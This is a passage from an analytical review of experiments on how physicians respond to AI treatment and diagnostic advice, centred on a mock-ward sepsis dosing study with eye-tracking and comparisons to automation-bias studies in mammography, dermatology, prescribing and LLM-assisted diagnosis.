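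Margaret Kim, a real patient given a fictional name, is 63 and has a kidney infection. She arrives in intensive care with a blood pressure of 71/53 after receiving a litre of fluid. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment for her were 24 percentage points more likely than those without advice to choose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she did not respond. The AI could not have recommended this plan, because none of its 12 treatments depended on how the patient responded.

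The researchers think that surprising advice prompted physicians to reassess the patient and then move partway toward the AI's plan. Seven participants wrote that the AI made them think harder or reconsider the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt like being watched and judged. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI made them second-guess their plan.

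Physicians who saw lists did not adapt poor advice in the same way. Those given options to consider chose a listed plan more often, whether the list was good or poor, and some found conflicting suggestions frustrating. When a list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

The evidence for adaptation is limited because the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covered only six cases. If the best plan was next to the AI's in most of the cases with poor advice, physicians could have reached it just by moving partway toward the recommendation, without recognising what was wrong with it. Testing this would require more cases, including some in which the best plan and the AI's plan are on opposite sides of the physician's first choice.

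An accept-or-reject measure would count every adjacent plan as a rejection. Researchers using it could conclude that the AI had no effect on these decisions, even though it may have helped physicians find a better treatment. They also couldn't distinguish a physician who adapted the advice from one who never read it.

In the Imperial simulation, harm could go undetected with the same kind of measure. A compromise can be sensible when the AI's plan is only slightly wrong, but a dose partway to an extreme overdose can still be dangerous. Researchers could detect this by having specialists rate each physician's first and final doses without knowing the AI's recommendation. If the ratings fell after unsafe advice, that would indicate harm, even among physicians who said they would stop the AI's dose.

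## Where physicians looked, and whether explanations helped them

Developers often add an explanation to each AI recommendation, hoping that physicians who see why the system chose a dose will notice when the reason is poor and reject the dose. The Imperial team displayed four explanations next to every dose and used eye-tracking glasses to record whether physicians looked at them.

### From an explanation to a refusal

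Nagendran and colleagues divide this hope into four steps. A physician sees an unsafe recommendation, sees an explanation for it, notices a flaw in the explanation or finds nothing in it that would justify such an unusual dose, and then rejects the advice.

The third step fails if physicians don't read the explanation or if they find it convincing. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is sensible when the advice is good, but a plausible explanation for a dangerous dose could also prompt it.

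People may also accept advice without judging the explanation. In the grade-prediction experiment by Shafti and colleagues, AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation did not seem to matter. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the presence of any explanation as a sign that the advice was worth following.

### How the glasses recorded attention

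The glasses had three cameras, one filming the room from the physician's viewpoint and two filming the eyes. Software located the pupils and calculated where in the room the physician was looking. To calibrate it, physicians looked at markers on a laptop and then on a 60-inch television, from one and two metres away. At the start of each trial, they pointed to the words they were reading on the handover note, as a final check.

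The researchers used printed tags similar to QR codes to mark four surfaces in the recordings: the mannequin, the vital signs monitor, the paper chart and the AI screen. They marked each explanation on the screen as a separate area. Their main measure was the number of fixations, or moments when the eye rests on one spot, on each surface. They also measured blink rate, because people usually blink less when they concentrate.

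Only 19 of the 38 physicians provided usable gaze data. For the others, the glasses could not detect the pupils, the calibration failed or the connection to the laptop broke. Festor and colleagues write that there was no evidence of bias from this loss, and the share of men did stay almost the same (68%, against 66% in the full sample). But the share of senior physicians fell from 55% to 32%, because 13 of the 17 juniors had usable data and only 6 of the 21 seniors did. If seniority were unrelated to the loss, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

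The gaze results therefore mostly describe junior doctors, and experience can affect doctors' eye movements. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of dermatologists diagnosing skin images with AI help. More experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer fixations.

### Four explanations on one screen

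The researchers invented the explanations but modelled them on types that real dosing systems could produce. The last column of the table compares how much physicians looked at each explanation with how much they would have looked at it by chance, given the share of their view it filled.

| Explanation | What it told the physician | Gaze relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in expected value | How much better the AI rates its recommended dose than the alternatives, in words | 4.2 |
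| Predicted mortality | How the AI expects a change in dose to affect the risk of death in the short term | 5.3 |
| Most important inputs | The five pieces of patient data that contributed most to the recommendation | 3.3 |
| Training cases | The three past cases that most influenced what the AI had learned | 6.1 |

In a real system, some of these explanations would be more useful than others for catching errors. The expected value and the predicted mortality are the AI's own estimates, which a physician cannot check at the bedside. If the AI is wrong about how noradrenaline affects a patient with leaking heart valves, both estimates will probably contain the same mistake. The inputs and training cases give a physician more to check. The physician might notice that the list of inputs omits the leaking valves, or that the past patients had healthy hearts.

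### More attention to unsafe advice

Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a statistically significant 37% increase. The simplest interpretation is that they noticed something odd and kept looking at it. Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern among dermatologists, who made 19.6 fixations per image when they disagreed with the AI and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7.

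Part of the increase in the mock ward may be due to the extra time physicians had in front of the screen while the nurse tried to persuade them, which happened in half of the unsafe trials. The researchers do not report in the main text of either paper whether they excluded this time from the counts. They could have reduced the problem by comparing fixations per minute.

The explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention the screen received almost entirely to the recommendation itself. However, fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than half.

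An earlier summary of the work, *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*, states that attention to the explanations "does not differ" between safe and unsafe advice. The 2024 paper adds the caveat that the sample was too small to detect a difference. The researchers used a test for two independent groups, although the same 19 physicians had seen both kinds of advice. A paired test would have made better use of the data, because it compares each physician's counts for safe and unsafe advice and so removes the variation in how much different physicians look around.

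Physicians did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that physicians wanted to "debug" the recommendation by returning to the patient's data. But these physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose. Someone who has prescribed 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline doesn't need to reread the chart to see that 0.75 is far too much, though they might if the AI recommended 0.20.

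Physicians blinked about 24 times a minute when looking at the AI screen and its explanations, and 12 times when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. The higher rate could mean that they concentrated less on the AI. It may also reflect talking, since people blink more when they talk and the physicians had to answer several questions while the advice was on display.

### Looking at an explanation and finding it useful

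After the session, physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations from 0 to 4. The explanations in general averaged 3.2, but the training cases averaged 1.4. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types of explanation.

The training cases had the lowest rating, yet physicians looked at them the most for their size. This may be just because the cases took longer to read, since they contained a lot of text while the list of inputs was mostly graphical. Gaze time from the glasses does not show whether a physician was interested, confused or reading slowly.

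Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on users' ratings alone to evaluate explanations. That seems right, but the lack of correlation doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, because a physician may understand a helpful chart at a glance and spend a minute reading a useless paragraph.

A smaller study compared clinicians' ratings of explanations with their performance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The AI's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change could be due to chance. Clinicians whose estimates had improved tended to be the ones who called the explanations helpful. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the result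 suggests that clinicians may have some sense of whether an explanation helps them.

The Imperial team had also hoped to use gaze to identify physicians who were especially likely to follow the AI or to prescribe unusual doses. It found no strong link between either tendency and the number of fixations or the blink rate.

### Whether the explanations failed

Nagendran and colleagues write that the explanations "did not appear to 'rescue' decision-makers" from unsafe advice. The experiment can't establish this, mainly because the advice came with an explanation in every trial. Physicians said they would stop more than four-fifths of the unsafe doses, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped more or fewer without the explanations.

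The explanations also had little chance to help, because the researchers showed the same ones for each patient with both the safe and the unsafe dose. The woman with infected heart valves had the same list of important inputs whether the AI recommended 0.02 micrograms of noradrenaline or 0.47. An explanation that doesn't change with the dose can't show what is wrong with a particular dose, except perhaps by failing to match it. The researchers kept the explanations identical to avoid adding another variable, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. As a result, they did not test the third step, in which a physician sees that the AI has reasoned badly.

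Even with better explanations, the amount of attention physicians paid to them would be an uncertain guide to whether they helped. The team reasoned that if explanations helped physicians reject unsafe advice, physicians might look at them more when the advice was unsafe. But physicians could read every explanation with the same care and reject the advice only when they found a flaw. More attention would not prove that the explanations had helped either, because physicians might study an explanation closely and then let it persuade them.

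Because all four explanations appeared together, the results also can't show whether one helped and another distracted. The data are compatible with explanations being useful, useless or harmful.

### What a better experiment would vary

Nagendran and colleagues propose a six-arm experiment that would combine safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If explanations work as hoped, physicians should stop more unsafe doses when an explanation exposes the error than when they see no explanation. If a poor explanation lowers the stopping rate, it has made dangerous advice more persuasive. The safe arms would show whether explanations also prevent needless refusals. The team estimates that comparing the four types of explanation separately would require at least ten arms.

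Such an experiment would have to be much larger. If good explanations raised the stopping rate for extreme doses from 82% to 92%, researchers would need about 175 unsafe trials in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if all trials counted as independent. With two unsafe trials per physician and three unsafe arms, that would require more than 260 physicians.

Less extreme doses would make the researchers' task easier, because physicians would miss more of them, leaving explanations more room to help. If a good explanation raised the stopping rate from 50% to 70%, a study would need about 135 physicians. A mock ward still couldn't easily accommodate that many, so researchers might have to use vignettes for the main comparison and a simulation to check whether the result holds at the bedside. The Imperial team also recommends showing the advice on an ordinary computer,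 inside a copy of the hospital's record system, because the large television it used was unlike the screens doctors normally use.

### When an explanation reveals the error

Jabbour and colleagues also compared AI advice with and without explanations, in a randomised vignette study published in 2023 and described in AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states saw a series of AI diagnoses, some of them from deliberately biased models. The biased advice seriously reduced their diagnostic accuracy.

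The explanations in this study showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood this had a good reason to ignore the advice, yet the explanations did not help participants recover from the drop in accuracy. This is stronger evidence against the hope that explanations would help than the Imperial gaze data, because the researchers had a comparison group and the explanations revealed the error.

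Clinicians may not have known how to interpret those images. Newer systems can explain a diagnosis in ordinary language, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

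Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures do not support this well, because radiologists accepted errors less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the list, they followed the wrong top diagnosis 80.0% of the time.

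The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), and radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses more readily. These differences seem to explain the benefit over the plain format. When the researchers included only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Four wrong diagnoses are too few to measure precisely how radiologists respond to errors.

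### More agreement, with little better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) shows a similar pattern more clearly. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35, so participants remained poor at telling good advice from bad.

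Explanations of this kind can still improve average performance if the AI is usually right, because people then gain by agreeing with it more often. But they would be a weak defence against the rare dangerous dose, and could even make clinicians less likely to stop it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

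The wider evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. In two others, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as developers would want.

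Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This is the most direct evidence in favour of explanations, but the overall score combines the two abilities, so it could rise if clinicians accepted more good advice without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

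Averages can also hide large differences between people. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, one clinician agreed with the AI 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Neither experience nor prior opinions about AI predicted who would benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Intensive care doctors may therefore be harder to mislead than participants in many online experiments.

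### Explanations that send people back to the evidence

Some designers have tried to make explanations easier to check. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for there.

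When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds against 4.3). Festor and colleagues did not see this kind of checking in the mock ward. Participants with the card rejected more of the wrong advice (56.5% against 51.2%), but with about 168 such decisions in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues do not present it as evidence of better diagnosis.

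An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked staff rotas with AI advice. When the advice included explanations, the median share of fixations on the rota fell from 71% to 64%. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the rota by eye. Checking less saves time when the advice is right, but a user who stops checking will miss any error that the explanation leaves out.

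## Why clinicians in other experiments followed wrong advice more often

Physicians in the Imperial simulation stopped 82% of the unsafe doses. In most other experiments with planted errors, clinicians resisted wrong advice much less often, even when they had years of experience or knew that the AI could be wrong. These experiments differ from the Imperial simulation in so many ways that none can show by itself why the Imperial physicians did better. But comparisons within several of them make some explanations more plausible than others.

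### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. A supposed AI suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the 11 inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the 11 moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and the five very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

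*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a larger experiment. In it, 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, and the AI suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Their accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

Both comparisons are between different images, and the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. In this experiment, 223 dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The researchers picked five lesions at random for the AI to get wrong. Their counts show that the dermatologists' final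 answers were correct 70% of the time when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong, a gap of 27 percentage points. But 16 points of that gap were already present in their first answers, before they saw any advice. The wrong advice itself lowered their accuracy by only 7 points.

Harder images are unlikely to explain all of the 50-point gap in the larger mammography experiment. The radiologists there could choose whether to open the AI's suggestion, and they were correct 61% of the time when they didn't open it. Their errors also tended to match the AI's in size and direction.

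*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoided the problem by testing the same readers on the same images twice. The ten readers worked in Britain's national breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the images alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is the best evidence that wrong advice can seriously mislead experienced specialists, although the sample was small. The size of the effect varies between studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes an experiment in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

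### Bad information or trust in a machine

A physician may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or because it is plausible and they don't know enough to see that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2026, has led to a dispute over which of these it measured.

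The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received the chatbot's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

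Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, including three for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

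Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this may be the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. The objection is strong, because a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note could also mislead a physician. The researchers would have needed to present the same errors as a colleague's opinion to some physicians to show that the technology mattered.

The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm of wrong recommendations from the benefit of correct ones. If physicians working alone would also have scored 73%, the flawed set did no harm overall and the original set helped.

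The remedy may depend on why physicians follow wrong advice. General warnings about AI might help if they give machines too much credit, but if plausible errors mislead them whatever the source, they need help finding the particular errors. A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested both kinds of help together. All 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part helped, but the traffic light is more likely to have done so because it indicated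 which recommendations to doubt.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Most research on clinicians and AI is about diagnosis. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 88 were about interpreting diagnostic information and 26 were about treatment. Only six of those 26 measured whether decisions changed or whether they were safe. Outside sepsis, the closest experiment on drugs is an older one that used simple alerts.

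Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The researchers told the students that the prescribing software's alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against its built-in drug reference.

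The system gave no alerts for three patients. For three others, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For the last three, it didn't mention the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead.

| Student's error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Lyell and colleagues included patients without alerts, so they could show that students did worse with faulty software than with none, which the chatbot trial could not. Their experiment doesn't show whether students would have trusted a pharmacist's mistaken warning any less. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no significant difference to either kind of error.

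The 78% figure concerns a danger for which the system gave no alert. Students may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the drug was safe, much as the breast screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. In the mock ward, the AI always displayed a dose, so the physician always had something specific to question.

The screening readers handled false alarms much better. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, they cleared it more often than they had without the AI (39% against 21%). One reason may be that the AI gave each mark a suspicion score. On one healthy mammogram, the highest score was only 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the image fell from six to two.

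In contrast, Lyell's students followed most of the false alerts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms also misled inexperienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI.

Following a false alarm can feel like the cautious choice. A student who leaves out a drug avoids harming the patient with it, and a radiologist who reports a doubtful aneurysm avoids missing a real one. For most of the Imperial patients, the cautious choice was to reject the AI's advice, because it recommended far too much of a powerful drug. This may have made the advice easier to refuse, but no experiment described here has tested whether clinicians resist reckless advice more than overcautious advice.

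### Being asked outright

Researchers in the mock ward asked physicians directly whether they would stop the AI's dose. Lyell's correct alerts had a similar effect because they made students either remove the drug or give a reason for keeping it. Students prescribed the dangerous drug 8% of the time with these alerts and 49% of the time without them. But the alerts also explained what was wrong with the drug, so making students decide can't account for the whole drop.

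In a more recent experiment, asking clinicians directly whether they accepted an AI's advice was not enough to stop them from following wrong advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 written cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and had to accept or reject the advice. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants gained or lost points for each answer and then learned whether the AI had been right.

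The clinicians accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, the share of wrong recommendations accepted is 52%.

Feedback did not make participants better at rejecting wrong advice. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations. The later cases may have been harder, but by then participants had seen plenty of evidence that the AI was unreliable.

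In signal detection terms, Choudhury's participants had a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.0, compared with 1.45 in the mock ward. They also leaned toward accepting advice (*c* = 0.49), while the Imperial physicians leaned slightly toward stopping it (*c* = −0.17). If Choudhury's participants had kept their *d′* but been as ready to reject advice as the Imperial physicians, they would have rejected about 75% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, but also about 37% of the correct ones.

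Most of the gap between 50% and 82% could therefore be due to how willing participants were to say no. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because Choudhury's participants only judged advice, while some Imperial physicians may have stopped a dose because they were uneasy about automatic treatment.

The two groups differed in other ways too. Nurses do not usually make these diagnoses, and nobody verified the participants' professional credentials. Even so, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. Some may have had doubts and accepted the advice anyway. Clinicians with such doubts might refuse more often when asked whether to stop a treatment than when asked whether to accept advice, but researchers would have to put both questions to similar clinicians to find out.

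### Deciding before seeing the advice

The Imperial physicians chose a dose before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. Küper's dermatologists also answered first, but most of them seem to have paid little attention to the AI. When their first answer was correct and the AI's was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in only 82 of 569 cases (14%). When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

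An earlier experiment suggests that answering first was not the main reason for this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists also classified lesions without AI before seeing its answers. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 46% of the time.

General practitioners often followed wrong advice even after giving their own answer first. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, the skin experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cited, general practitioners assessed each lesion before and after seeing the AI's advice, yet only 10% correctly disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, so they were evidently willing to use the AI. Those who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting its errors. Lyell and colleagues describe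 a similar result for prescribing, where general practitioners changed correct answers to incorrect ones after wrong advice.

Giving their own answer first therefore seems to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice only if they have good reason to be confident in that answer. Intensive care doctors have experience prescribing noradrenaline, but a general practitioner who has guessed that a mole is benign may have little reason to prefer that guess to the AI's answer.

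More direct evidence comes from older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists are more likely to misuse such software when they see its marks from the start than when they first read the image alone. This supports the idea that the order matters, but the effect could differ for drug doses.

### The experiments compared

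The table gives the main differences between the Imperial simulation and six of the other experiments.

| Study | Task | Size of the error | Answered first | Warning or training | Asked outright | Share of advice that was wrong | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Dose two drugs in sepsis | Extreme | Yes | Told that nobody had tested the tool on new patients | Yes, whether to stop the dose | 33% | Stopped 82% |
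| Dratsch and colleagues | Rate mammograms | Wrong category | No | First 10 suggestions were correct | No | 30%, after the first 10 | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Rate mammograms | One or two categories | No | Some saw a video on AI's limitations | No | 27% | 28% of ratings correct |
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | Diagnose written cases | Clinically serious | No | 20 hours of AI training | No | 50% in one group | Scores 14 points lower |
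| Choudhury and colleagues | Judge advice on written cases | Not graded | No | Feedback after each case | Yes, accept or reject | 52% | Accepted 50% |
| Küper and colleagues | Classify skin lesions | Benign instead of malignant, or the reverse | Yes | Told that the AI was 80% accurate | No | 21% | Gave up 14% of correct first answers |
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribe from a list | Significant to potentially lethal | No | Told that alerts could be wrong | Only about drugs with an alert | Wrong for a third of patients | Missed 78% of dangerous drugs, obeyed 64% of false alerts |

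Some of the apparent gap arises because the last column mixes different measures. Küper's dermatologists abandoned only 14% of their correct answers, but 56% of their final answers were wrong when the AI was wrong, because many had been wrong from the start. Measured by final answers, their results would look much closer to those of the mammography studies. The Imperial physicians might also have looked less impressive if researchers had judged their final prescriptions, since unsafe advice changed their noradrenaline doses.

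### Which differences probably matter

The size of the errors is probably a main reason for the gap. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so a wrong suggestion can look like a reasonable second opinion, while few intensive care doctors would consider a twelvefold overdose reasonable. But larger errors do not always alert people. In Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, the radiologists' own errors were largest for the two suggestions that were wrong by two categories instead of one. Two suggestions are not much evidence, and even these may have seemed plausible.

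Whether clinicians follow wrong advice also depends more on how easily they can see the error than on how dangerous it is. One of the drugs in Lyell's experiment could have killed the patient, but a student who didn't know about the danger saw only an ordinary drug on a list. The Imperial physicians, by contrast, could compare the AI's dose with their own and often with the patient's current dose.

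Expertise probably explains another part of the gap. Lyell tested students, and Choudhury tested mostly nurses on diagnoses. Inexperienced readers were easier to mislead in Dratsch's experiment and in the aneurysm study. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience. In Dratsch's experiment, even the five very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

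General warnings seem to matter less. Lyell's students ignored one, and Qazi's physicians did worse with flawed advice despite their training, but neither experiment included an unwarned group for comparison. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned some radiologists to watch a video about AI's pitfalls, and it made no significant difference. With only about 13 radiologists in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

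Across the experiments, clinicians did not clearly follow wrong advice less often when a larger share of the advice was wrong. Choudhury's participants saw the highest share and still accepted half of the errors. This weakens the suspicion that the Imperial physicians did well mainly because a third of the advice was dangerous, although intensive care doctors may react differently to repeated errors.

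*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The reasons for those effects are also uncertain. None of the experiments in the table varied whether clinicians decided first or whether a researcher asked them about stopping, so neither factor has been tested for drug doses.

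A mock ward would be a good place to test them. Researchers could let half of the physicians see the AI's dose before choosing their own. In a separate comparison, they could leave out the stop question and record how many physicians object to the dose unprompted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the stopping rate from 82% to 60%, they would need about 65 unsafe trials in each group. With two unsafe trials per physician, each comparison would take about 65 physicians, or more if a physician's two answers tend to be similar.

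## What a simulated stopping rate says about a real ward

A hospital considering a dosing system needs to know how often a dangerous dose would reach a patient. That depends on how often the software gives dangerous advice and how often physicians catch it. The mock-ward experiment measured only the second, with six invented patients.

### The estimate that 99.8% of decisions end safely

A technical report on the AI Clinician's safety combines the two. It estimates that a hazard is possible in 16% of treatment decisions, that the AI recommends something hazardous in 12% of those, and that clinicians miss 8% of the hazardous recommendations:

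$$0.16\times 0.12\times 0.08\approx 0.0015$$

About 0.15% of decisions would then end with a hazardous dose, and the other 99.8% would end safely.

The 16% and 12% match the 2022 study of hazards in the Boston records. The conditions for the study's four hazards arose 158,028 times in 984,269 decision points (16%). The retrained AI Clinician made 18,929 hazardous choices, which is 12% of those 158,028 cases and 1.9% of all decision points. The 8% is the share of unsafe trials in which the Imperial physicians neither stopped the dose nor asked for help.

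The 8% miss rate assumes that every colleague a physician calls will catch the error. If only the doses a physician stops count as caught, the miss rate is 18%. The share of decisions that end safely then falls only from 99.8% to 99.7%, but the number of hazardous doses that reach patients more than doubles, from 15 to 35 in every 10,000 decisions.

Clinicians have little effect on the headline figure of 99.8% because the AI's hazardous choices are rare. Even if clinicians let all of them through, 98.1% of decisions would still be safe. By the same definitions, 97.8% of the Boston doctors' own decisions were safe without any AI. The 99.8% therefore comes mainly from old records, with only a small part from the simulation.

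The calculation also treats every stopped dose as a safe outcome, although the physician then has to choose another dose. When a hazard was possible, the Boston doctors chose the hazardous treatment about 14% of the time, slightly more often than the retrained AI. A physician who has just recognised a dangerous dose will probably avoid the same mistake, so the replacement should usually be safer than this rate suggests, but it won't always be safe.

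Finally, the percentages are shares of decisions, not of patients. The original AI Clinician makes a recommendation every four hours, or 18 times in three days. If misses occurred at random, a miss rate of 8% would mean that 2.7% of patients received at least one hazardous dose in that time, and a miss rate of 18% would mean that 6% did. In practice, misses would probably cluster in certain patients, so fewer patients would receive a hazardous dose, but some would receive several.

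### When software and physician fail on the same patient

Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if physicians catch errors as often in the cases where the AI tends to make them as they did in the mock ward. They may not, because the AI and the physicians may misjudge some of the same patients.

Suppose hard cases make up 20% of decisions, and physicians miss half of the unsafe advice in those cases but 10% elsewhere. Their average miss rate is then 18%. If the AI's errors are spread evenly, 0.35% of decisions end badly, as before. But if 80% of the errors occur in hard cases, physicians miss 42% of them, and 0.8% of decisions end badly. The average performance of the AI and the physicians is the same in both scenarios.

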